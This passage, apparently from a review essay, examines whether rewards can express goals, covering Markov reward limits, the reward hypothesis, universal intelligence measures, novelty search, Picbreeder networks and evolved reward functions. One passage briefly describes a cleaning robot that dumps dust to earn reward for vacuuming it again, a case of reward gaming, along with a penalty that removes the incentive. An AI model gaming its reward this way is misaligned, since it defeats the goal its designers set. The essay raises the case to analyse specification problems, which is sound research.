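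Their most telling counterexample uses only two states, morning and evening, and two actions, taking a pill and skipping it. Suppose a patient must take exactly one pill a day. Alice is equally happy with either time, but two pills are an overdose and none leaves the patient untreated. Let the morning rewards be p for taking a pill and q for skipping it, and the evening rewards be r for taking a pill and s for skipping it.

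| Morning, evening | Return over the day | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Take, skip | p + γs | Yes |
| Skip, take | q + γr | Yes |
| Take, take | p + γr | No |
| Skip, skip | q + γs | No |

The returns of the two acceptable plans add up to p + q + γ(r + s), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable plans. Suppose both acceptable plans are optimal, with a return of V each. The unacceptable plans then have a total of 2V, and since neither can exceed V, each must equal V. Any reward that makes both acceptable plans optimal therefore makes the overdose optimal too. Nor can any reward give both acceptable plans higher returns than both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable plans' returns differ, because two numbers cannot both be larger than two others with the same total.

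By contrast, a reward can partly convey the goal "at least one pill". A reward of 1 per pill ranks the three plans that meet this goal above skipping both, although it ranks the double dose highest. Abel and colleagues treat this as a looser kind of success because the acceptable plans do not all tie.

Skalse and Abate explain that, under a Markov reward, any mixture of the actions of two optimal policies is itself optimal. DeepMind (2021), in an account of its own work, gives the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both routes are optimal, both directions are optimal in every square, so a robot that moves back and forth is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability.

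To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so the percentages are little guide to how often the problem arises in practice, but they show that the pill example is not an isolated exception. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that either constructs a reward for a given task or shows that none exists.

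The pill example can be fixed by having the state also record whether the patient has already taken a pill today. An evening after a pill and an evening without one are then different states, and the reward can favor skipping the pill in the first and taking it in the second. The limit therefore applies to a reward together with a particular description of the world, and defenders of reward can deal with many counterexamples by adding memory. This also makes Roitblat's credit claim precise. Someone had to notice that the morning's pill mattered in the evening, and the reward could not express the goal until that person had changed the description.

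A goal is harder to repair when the designer does not know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give a natural example, the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started. An ordinary reward depends on what happens, but this instruction concerns what could happen. In a familiar building, the designer could list every room the robot could not return from and attach a penalty to each. In an unfamiliar building, the designer has no such list and is relying on the robot to find those rooms. Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method that would estimate, as the robot goes along, whether it could still return, and would adjust the reward accordingly. A system could learn to pursue this goal, but the designer would have to give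 it something richer than an ordinary reward.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. It is older than the hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence and is about goals, not abilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one also accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of achieving goals, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

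They set out to find exactly when the hypothesis is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to one history or another. A history is everything the agent observes and does. Four of their conditions on these preferences come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences that meet these four behave as if each history had a numerical value, or utility, and the best gamble were the one with the highest average utility.

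Completeness requires that, for any two options, either one is better or both are equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some values may not be comparable at all. Their examples include happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they note that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. A person who cannot rank the walk and the breakfast need not consider them tied. If they were tied, slightly better coffee would make breakfast the better option, but the person may still be unable to rank the two after the coffee improves. Because an agent has to do something, a designer who writes a reward will rank the options anyway, and the reward will then contain a decision that was not part of the goal.

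Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Suppose three flatmates tell a robot to clean whichever room most of them would rather have clean. Ann ranks the kitchen first, then the bathroom, then the hall. Bob's order is bathroom, hall, kitchen, and Carla's is hall, kitchen, bathroom. Two of the three prefer the kitchen to the bathroom, two prefer the bathroom to the hall, and two prefer the hall to the kitchen. No reward can represent these majority preferences. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal is circular, which seems fair here, since the flatmates' instruction doesn't determine which room the robot should clean first.

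Independence is easiest to see in their fruit example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and some chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and the chocolate. A goal that limits an average can break this condition. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average energy use within 10 units a day. One plan makes 5 deliveries on 10 units and another makes 8 on 12 units, so the firm prefers the first because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day between following the chosen plan and staying in the garage. The first plan then averages 2.5 deliveries on 5 units, and the second averages 4 deliveries on 6 units. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the second plan.

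Attitudes to risk can also violate independence, as in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais that *Three Dogmas* cites. In a common version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

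Suppose a hospital's managers prefer a spotless ward to an ordinarily clean one, and prefer either to an injured patient. Continuity requires that some gamble between the spotless ward and the injury be exactly as good to them as the ordinary ward for certain. Managers who would accept no risk of injury for a cleaner ward violate this condition. People probably claim such absolute priorities more often than they act on them, since they will risk a car accident to drive across town for a slightly better restaurant.

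These four conditions are enough to define a reward that equals, at each step, the amount by which the latest event changed the value of the agent's whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. To get a reward that depends only on the latest experience, they add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

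The fifth condition concerns delay, where the same event is placed before two futures, one better than the other. The event may leave the difference in value between them unchanged or shrink it by a factor that depends only on the event, but it may not reverse it. If the factor is 0.9, a difference of 6 becomes 5.4. The patient's goal breaks this condition because taking a pill in the evening is better than taking none if the patient took no pill that morning, but worse if the patient did.

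A strong dislike of variability can also make the best choice depend on the past. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. Suppose the goal is a high average total, minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot solve this just by choosing the reward values more carefully. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of events alike, their returns can differ only by a fixed amount and a change of scale. The designer therefore cannot make the tenth point worth less than the first in every environment, but can again add memory, this time of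 what the agent has received so far.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions, provided that the discount may vary from one event to another. They say that this neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. They also consider the psychological evidence, associated mainly with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people's choices often violate the classical conditions. They reply that what people want is separate from how they pursue it, and that the theorem assumes goals can be rationally expressed.

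This answer works for the flatmates' circular vote, but the delivery firm is not confused. A cap on average energy use is a sensible instruction that engineers often give. The reward hypothesis is therefore false if taken literally as a claim about all goals. Still, a large and useful class of goals does meet the conditions, and more goals will meet them if the designer is free to add to the state.

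### One number or several

If a single number cannot represent every sensible goal, an obvious alternative is to use several. Vamplew and colleagues argued for this, disagreeing with Silver and colleagues. Animals seem to have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst. A machine that keeps its rewards separate can rebalance them when its user's priorities change, without relearning everything. With only one total, a large enough gain in one respect can outweigh serious harm in another. Skalse and Abate say this case rests on qualitative arguments and biological evidence, and they add the mathematical result that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them.

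A weighted sum cannot express some goals that involve fairness. Suppose the robot has time for ten cleaning visits, each to either Ann's room or Bob's, and should do as well as possible by whichever of them it serves worse. The best division is five visits each, but no weighted sum of Ann's visits and Bob's makes that division the single best one. If the weights are equal, every division has the same total. If one weight is even slightly larger, the highest total comes from giving that person all ten visits.

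Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that, under certain assumptions, a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' welfare. Their theorem is stronger in that it considers only the gambles an agent could bring about in its environment.

Bowling and colleagues agree that several rewards can express more than one can, but they point out that this requires giving up at least one of the five conditions. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a goal that breaks a condition is defective or is a good goal that the formalism cannot express. Fair treatment of two flatmates looks like a good goal, which favours Vamplew and colleagues. Existing algorithms can learn many goals of this sort, so there is little practical reason to insist on a single reward.

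However, several rewards do not answer the wider critique any better than one does, because the designer must supply each reward and also the rule for trading them off. A machine with separate signals for hunger and thirst may resemble an animal more closely than a machine with one signal, but a person still chose those signals.

### Measuring intelligence over all goals at once

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid favouring any particular goal. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots, and they built it by averaging an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

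Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The Υ on the left is the intelligence of an agent π, which is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. The sum runs over all environments μ. Each is a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The total reward in any environment is capped at 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

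Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity by comparing it to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which a person continues a sequence of shapes. Many continuations are possible, but the test counts the simplest one as correct.

The measure answers one part of the critique well. A program that only plays chess would score badly, because chess is one environment among infinitely many. To score well, an agent must work out, without instructions, what is rewarded in unfamiliar environments. Legg and Hutter took this idea from research on animals. Experimenters cannot explain a task to a rat, so they guide it with food. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that such a test does not separate the ability to discover the task from the ability to carry it out.

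The agent still never chooses a goal, because each environment supplies one through its rewards. An agent that ignored those rewards to pursue its own project would get a low score, however ingenious the project. Legg and Hutter's defence is that a system without a goal might have the capacity for intelligence, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. This is convincing as a point about measurement, since nobody can tell whether an action is clever without some idea of what it is for. But it shows only that there must be a goal, not that the examiner must supply it. An observer could let a system choose its own project and then judge how well it does. Systems with different projects would be difficult to compare, however, and a common reward avoids that problem.

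A more technical problem is that the weights depend on the programming language, or in the theory on the reference machine, because this choice determines the length of the shortest program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that it makes the measure "entirely subjective". For example, a language could use a single bit to stand for an environment that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that stays still and 0 to an agent that acts at the first step. This environment would have a weight of one half, and all the others together would have at most one half. An agent that never acts would then score at least 0.5, and one that acts at the first step could never score more than 0.5, however well it did in the other environments.

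The choice of language matters here because an environment's weight falls exponentially with the length of its program. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But an extra 20 bits reduces an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which is easily enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

Without weights, an agent could be called better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is better than another in this sense across all computable environments. This is because, much as with the wall-hitting robot, some environment rewards doing exactly what a given policy does, however foolish the policy is. What counts as a perfect agent also depends on the weights. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement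 Learning* (2016), shows that the agent with maximal intelligence is the one with the best average under the chosen weights, so a different choice can produce a different ideal.

In practice the problem may be less severe. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports a working test built from random programs in one very simple language. Agents the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language made no qualitative difference. This suggests that one would have to search deliberately to find a language as perverse as the one that rewards idleness. But the researchers tried only one language and its close variants, and they judged the results by whether the ranking matched their prior beliefs about the agents.

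Even a natural choice of language for describing environments biases the score toward those with short descriptions. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet performance in those that need 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines the score. The designer of a measure that averages over all goals therefore still has to decide how much each goal counts.

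Definitions that start from something other than reward also need some standard of success. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including reward maximisation, and prefers the ability to predict. Chen then has to add an ability to benefit from predictions, because prediction alone does not explain what an agent does. Deciding what counts as a benefit requires a standard of success.

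### What a reward means

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose that rewards are the syntax of goals, meaning their written form and the rules for combining them. The semantics, or what the rewards mean, consists of preferences between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing until it belongs to a language. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, so it rewords the goal without changing its meaning. On this view, inverse reinforcement learning has trouble recovering a reward partly because it must infer the wording of a goal from its meaning.

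Adding a reward can also change the goal by accident. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, adds a reward for running faster than the day before. The best strategy is now to keep improving and slipping back forever. A 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell shows that the runner can avoid this by also losing reward for slipping back. The same remedy works for the cleaning robot that tips out its dust to vacuum it up again. If it lost a point whenever a clean room became dirty, then with discounting it would lose 0.9 points and gain only 0.81 each time it did this.

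Two wordings of a goal may mean nearly the same thing but differ in how useful they are. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are similar goals, but it is easier to plan from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. A goal's form also matters when goals have to be combined. Abel and Ho picture a rat that knows one path with a big cheese and a small blue one, and another with the same big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two paths, it could go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. The Frostbite network that Lake and colleagues described could not do this, because it had no representation of its goal that it could combine with another.

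Abel and Ho list eleven ways to specify goals, including short programs that generate rewards and temporal logic, which can express that one thing must happen before another. They class most of these as more expressive than a Markov reward. Markov rewards remain the standard largely because they are easy to compute with, so the usual form of a supplied goal reflects computational convenience as well as what people want.

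All of this work assumes that the preferences already exist. Alice decides what she wants before she writes a reward. The mathematics shows which goals she can convey in a given form, and what she has to add to the form when she can't, but not where her goals came from. Bowling and colleagues also allow the preferences to belong to the agent itself, and their theorem then applies with the same five conditions. The critics' main distinction, between a goal that a system has formed and a goal that somebody has given it, therefore makes no difference to the result. A system that generated its own objectives, as Gershman proposes, might meet all five conditions or break several of them, and so might a system that only follows orders.

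A theory of how goals arise would need an account of the agent that has them. Abel and colleagues observe in *Three Dogmas* that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, with its states, transitions and rewards, but no standard model of an agent.

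## Experiments that remove the fixed objective or evolve it

The proofs about rewards assume that somebody already has preferences. Several groups have instead run simulations in which the objective is not fixed. Most of these simulations use an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, normally measures progress towards a goal the designer has chosen. Some groups removed the goal from the score, one let people keep whichever candidates they liked, and others let reward functions mutate and compete.

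### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

An objective can mislead a search because the steps that lead to a goal do not always look like progress towards it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. They call a score deceptive if following it leads to such a dead end. If two-legged robots are scored on the distance they cover, early robots do best by falling forward as far as they can. A robot that has begun to swing its legs, as walking requires, scores badly if the swinging makes it fall sooner. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to say in advance which steps deserve a reward.

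Their alternative, novelty search, replaces fitness with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour in numbers. The program then keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared, and scores each new candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

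ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. The candidates with the highest ρ reproduce.

In a hypothetical maze, a corridor ends in a wall at position 12, with the exit just behind it at 13. The only way round is a side passage at position 3. Earlier robots stopped at 10, 11 and 12. One new robot stops at 11.5 and another at 3. If robots are scored by closeness to the exit, the first scores higher because it is 1.5 away and the second is 10 away. If they are scored by novelty, measured as the mean squared distance to the k = 2 nearest earlier stopping points, the first scores 0.25 because both neighbours are half a unit away. The second scores (49 + 64)/2 = 56.5, so the search continues from the side passage.

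Lehman and Stanley tested this in two simulated mazes with dead ends near the exit. A small neural network steered each robot, using six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the exit. The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. One version chose parents by fitness, measured as closeness to the exit at the end of a run. Another chose them by novelty, measured as the squared distance between stopping points. A third chose them at random. All other settings were the same.

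| Parents chosen for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, trying to reach the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search for the exit. In 50 runs with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance walked 6.8 metres.

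The result depends less than one might expect on how the designer describes behaviour. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into 16 squares, and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower, but it still succeeded. Describing each robot only by its distance from the exit did more harm, cutting the successes to 11 of 40. This description treats robots equally far from the exit as the same, even when they are on completely different routes.

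Novelty search also depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could leave the maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which was not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can always stop somewhere new without learning to navigate corridors. With the walls in place, robots had to learn to steer around obstacles to reach new places, so the walls helped direct the search, as an objective usually does. The designers also chose to measure novelty by where a robot stopped, which is how success in a maze is defined. If they had measured how often a robot turned instead, the search would not have rewarded robots for reaching new places.

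Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. They expect it to do badly at tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physics limits the possible behaviours, and they suggest using an ordinary objective to refine the rough solutions it finds. Novelty search still has an objective in the strict sense, since the algorithm is designed to raise ρ. The objective is unusual because a behaviour's score falls as more robots behave that way. By Gershman's test it is partly self-generated, since the score depends on the system's own history.

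### Two networks that draw the same skull

Novelty search concerns whether a system reaches a solution. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2025) ask whether the route also affects the solution's internal structure. Their material comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced the next 15. Nobody set a target, so a visitor whose picture of an egg happened to turn into something like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

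A small network generates each picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour. Running it on every point draws the picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. A researcher can draw each neuron's output in the same way to see how the network builds the final image.

Kumar and colleagues took a network bred to draw a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layout but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull point by point using gradient descent. The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and no symmetry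 appears until the final output.

The researchers then varied single weights. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while every weight they varied in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The paper shows the best examples from each network, but the researchers also published the full set of sweeps. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images and with a more standard type of neuron. To check whether the trained network's disorder was only a result of how they had viewed its features, they combined its neurons differently, but the disorder remained.

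They call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that ought to vary separately affect one another. They compare it to badly written software with the same procedure copied into many files.

The skulls are an extreme case for the inference claim. Starting the cleaning robot in a different room revealed that it was playing back memorised moves. The skulls allow no such test on new inputs, because the picture already covers every input, and only changing the weights reveals the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis more precisely in terms of causal models, where two representations can be equivalent for every observation and still disagree under intervention. This does not establish how common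 the problem is.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a network like the trained skull network would be worse at learning new things, since small changes to its weights destroy what it has captured. The sweeps support this only indirectly, because they change one weight at a time, whereas training changes all the weights together in a direction chosen to reduce the loss.

It is also unclear whether the bred network is so orderly because it had no fixed target or because visitors guided its evolution. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and it lasted because visitors kept choosing symmetrical pictures. Kumar and colleagues note that people find symmetry beautiful. The experiment therefore compares a target of exact colours with many rounds of human choices, which also give the search a lot of guidance. In an earlier study,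 Brian Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no human selectors, and got networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the trained network's disorder comes more from the fixed target than from gradient descent. But neither comparison includes a search with no target and no people, so we cannot separate the two explanations.

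### Do large models have the same disorder?

The evidence for large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. The model seems to have the skill but apply it in only some contexts, though it may have seen fewer examples of the harder case. Studies of models' internal workings provide stronger evidence. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned to track the board, but partly through many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when a particular square had just been played and two others were occupied.

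GPT-4 adds up every kind of object correctly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model may have merged its separate procedures into one, or may have covered more cases while staying just as fractured. If failures count in favour of the hypothesis and successes do not count against it, behaviour alone cannot test it. Researchers would need a measure of fracture that works inside a large model, which has too many inputs to draw as a picture.

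They also acknowledge that a single skull may be too little for a network to learn symmetry as a rule, and suggest training on two, four, eight or trillions of skulls to see whether order emerges. Networks sometimes switch from memorised answers to a general method late in training, which is called grokking, and this might clean up some of the disorder. They expect the remaining damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data. This at least is a prediction about what models can do, and open problems in mathematics are a good place to test it.

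### Why evolution might reward drinking

Instead of removing the objective, one can ask where a good one comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two things that are easy to confuse. Fitness measures how well a whole life went. Reward is the signal an animal learns from while it is alive. Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough", which says little about the source of rewards. In the earlier paper, the best reward function r* for a given learner is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

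r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a learner's life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The learner receives reward r in an environment drawn at random from some range.

Their first simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with internal walls. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but which corners these are varies from one life to the next. Eating stops the animal's hunger for a single step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing. But a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let animals learn by trial and error for 75,000 steps. This is the best one they found:

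| State | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two states are rare because hunger returns so quickly. The gap of 0.04 between the first two rows is important because it makes thirst unpleasant in itself. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness had such a gap.

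The penalty helps because an animal rewarded only for eating has trouble learning that drinking is useful. Drinking helps it only if it then reaches the food and eats before it is thirsty again. Opposite corners are at least ten moves apart, and the chance of staying free of thirst for ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With the penalty, drinking improves the animal's reward immediately. Given unlimited time, an animal using the same learning method would learn the value of water from the fitness reward alone, so the penalty helps because the animal's life is short. If the penalty is too large, however, the animal spends more time free of thirst but less time fed.

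This explains a goal better than the after-the-fact accounts Roitblat complains about, because the dislike of thirst follows from the fitness measure, the environment and the learner's limits. It also predicts that the penalty for thirst should bring no advantage if thirsty animals could eat. But Singh and colleagues chose the fitness measure, the range of environments and the four states that a reward could depend on, and a computer tried every reward function on the list.

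Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, went further by removing the fitness score. Their agents move around a simulated plane, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Low energy and old age raise the chance of dying, and high energy raises the chance of having a child. The child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes. Some reward functions become more common because agents that have them leave more offspring, without any step that ranks the agents or picks the best.

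Each reward function had two adjustable numbers, one for eating and one for the effort of moving. A positive reward for food evolved from random starting values, as expected. The reward for effort became slightly negative in some cases, like fatigue. In others it became strongly positive, which surprised the researchers because it makes agents overactive and wastes energy. When they added low-energy or poisonous food, the rewards for these were less stable than the reward for ordinary food. So the goals that evolved were not always the ones an engineer would have chosen. But the researchers still wrote the rules for energy, birth and death, and decided that a reward could depend only on food and effort.

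### Habitats: a population of goals

In the most recent of these experiments, a language model writes the reward functions. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe a population of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a policy that has learned from it. Each generation goes through five steps:

1. Every new reward function gets a new policy, which trains on it from scratch. Older policies stay as they are.
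2. The system scores every policy under every reward function in the population.
3. A pair survives only if its own policy gets the highest score under its reward, and beats random behaviour.
4. A language model called the Planner studies the scores, decides how many new rewards to create, picks up to three parents for each, and writes a short instruction.
5. A second language model, the Mutator, turns each instruction into a working program.

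Here is a made-up example of the scores for three policies that arrange cards:

| Policy trained for | Score for ascending order | Score for a high middle card | Score for arithmetic patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| High middle card | 20 | 90 | 15 |
| Arithmetic patterns | 85 | 5 | 70 |

The policy trained for ascending order does well at its task, but the arithmetic policy does better, so the first pair disappears and the other two survive. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic goal similarly displaced four specialists at once. The Planner then proposed new goals, and the population became varied again.

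The survival rule favours goals that a policy can learn and that no other policy already achieves better, whether or not those goals are worth having. In a task where engineers normally want a cart to balance a pole upright, one surviving goal was to let the pole hang down while the cart cruised along the track.

Bolouri and colleagues used four environments: a card table with no rules of its own, the cart with its pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged cheetah. They ran each method in each environment with three random seeds. In one baseline, the language model wrote new rewards independently, and in the other, it modified surviving rewards without a Planner. To measure diversity, they compared the policies' rows of scores. Averaged over the four environments, Habitats reached a final diversity of 0.38, 1.8 times that of the baseline without a Planner and 2.5 times that of the baseline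 that wrote rewards independently.

These ratios are less impressive than they look. The Planner receives the diversity figure in every generation and instructions to explore when it is low, while neither baseline gets such guidance. Each method's diversity also depends on its own set of rewards, so the figures are not on the same scale, as Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers used ten card tasks chosen in advance and kept hidden from the system. They froze 15 policies from each method, trained a further policy to switch between them, and compared the result with a policy that had learned each task from scratch over 20,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the Habitats library had a win rate of 62%, counting ties as half a win, against 53% for the library made without a Planner and 47% for the library from independent writing. On average scores, the Habitats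 library beat the policy trained from scratch on three tasks, tied on five and lost on two. Its lead over the version without a Planner was less than one task in ten, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the library.

The tasks were also not very different from the library's goals. They included sorting cards in ascending order, collecting three of a kind, and placing two equal cards around a different one, and habitats had evolved goals very close to all three. This could be because the language model was trained on text about many card games, which makes it likely to produce the same patterns as the people who wrote the tasks. If so, the library is useful for human purposes partly because its goals have a human source.

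The prompts also contain human suggestions, including a request for a "SIMPLE and interesting objective" and examples for each environment. The paper showcases a cheetah that learned to gallop backwards, and the cheetah prompt includes "running backward" as an example. Other goals, such as crawling flat on the belly as fast as possible, are less similar to the listed examples. The choice of language model also had a large effect on diversity. On the card table, Gemini 4 Argon produced 62% more diversity than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model used in the main experiments, and 110% more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bolouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will improve with better models. It also suggests that much of the variety comes from the language model rather than the evolutionary procedure around it.

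### Defining open-ended learning

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and worthwhile things without a final goal. Under definitions from 2024, a system's products must be both novel and learnable to an observer, meaning the observer cannot fully predict what comes next but does learn from what came before. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that a system could meet these criteria forever without getting better at anything.

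They base their own definition on the bit-equivalent, the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions with a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over its life so far, keeps growing in proportion to time. This means there is always more reward to earn, but earning it requires learning more about the environment.

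They apply this only to bandit problems, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, but its actions never change its situation. Most familiar bandits are not open-ended. With eight machines, three bits are enough to name the best one, however long the game lasts. Even with infinitely many unrelated machines, the average number of bits needed is at most about 10 after a thousand plays and 20 after a million, far slower than growth in proportion to time.

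Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended bandit, in which an agent faces an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed value drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives their total value plus some noise. About 16% of the switches have a positive value. Turning on switches at random loses 1 point per switch on average, so the agent can increase its reward only by learning which switches have positive values, and there are always more to find. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, fails here because it would turn on infinitely many switches at once, but a modified version succeeds.

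The definition makes precise the requirement that new discoveries be useful, which novelty alone leaves out, and it bases usefulness on a reward that the environment supplies. It therefore does not apply directly to a system such as Habitats, which has no single reward to improve on, and it does not explain how an agent might come to care about switches.

### Has the objective only moved up a level?

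A critic can say that all these experiments moved the objective up a level instead of removing it. Novelty search uses a measure of novelty, and Picbreeder relied on its visitors' choices. Singh and colleagues supplied a fitness function, Kanagawa and Doya supplied rules of birth and death, and Bolouri and colleagues supplied a survival rule and two language models trained largely on human writing. People also chose the sensors, the possible actions and the form a reward could take. On this view the explanatory claim stands, because one can still ask why a system should seek novelty, or why its makers counted that as success.

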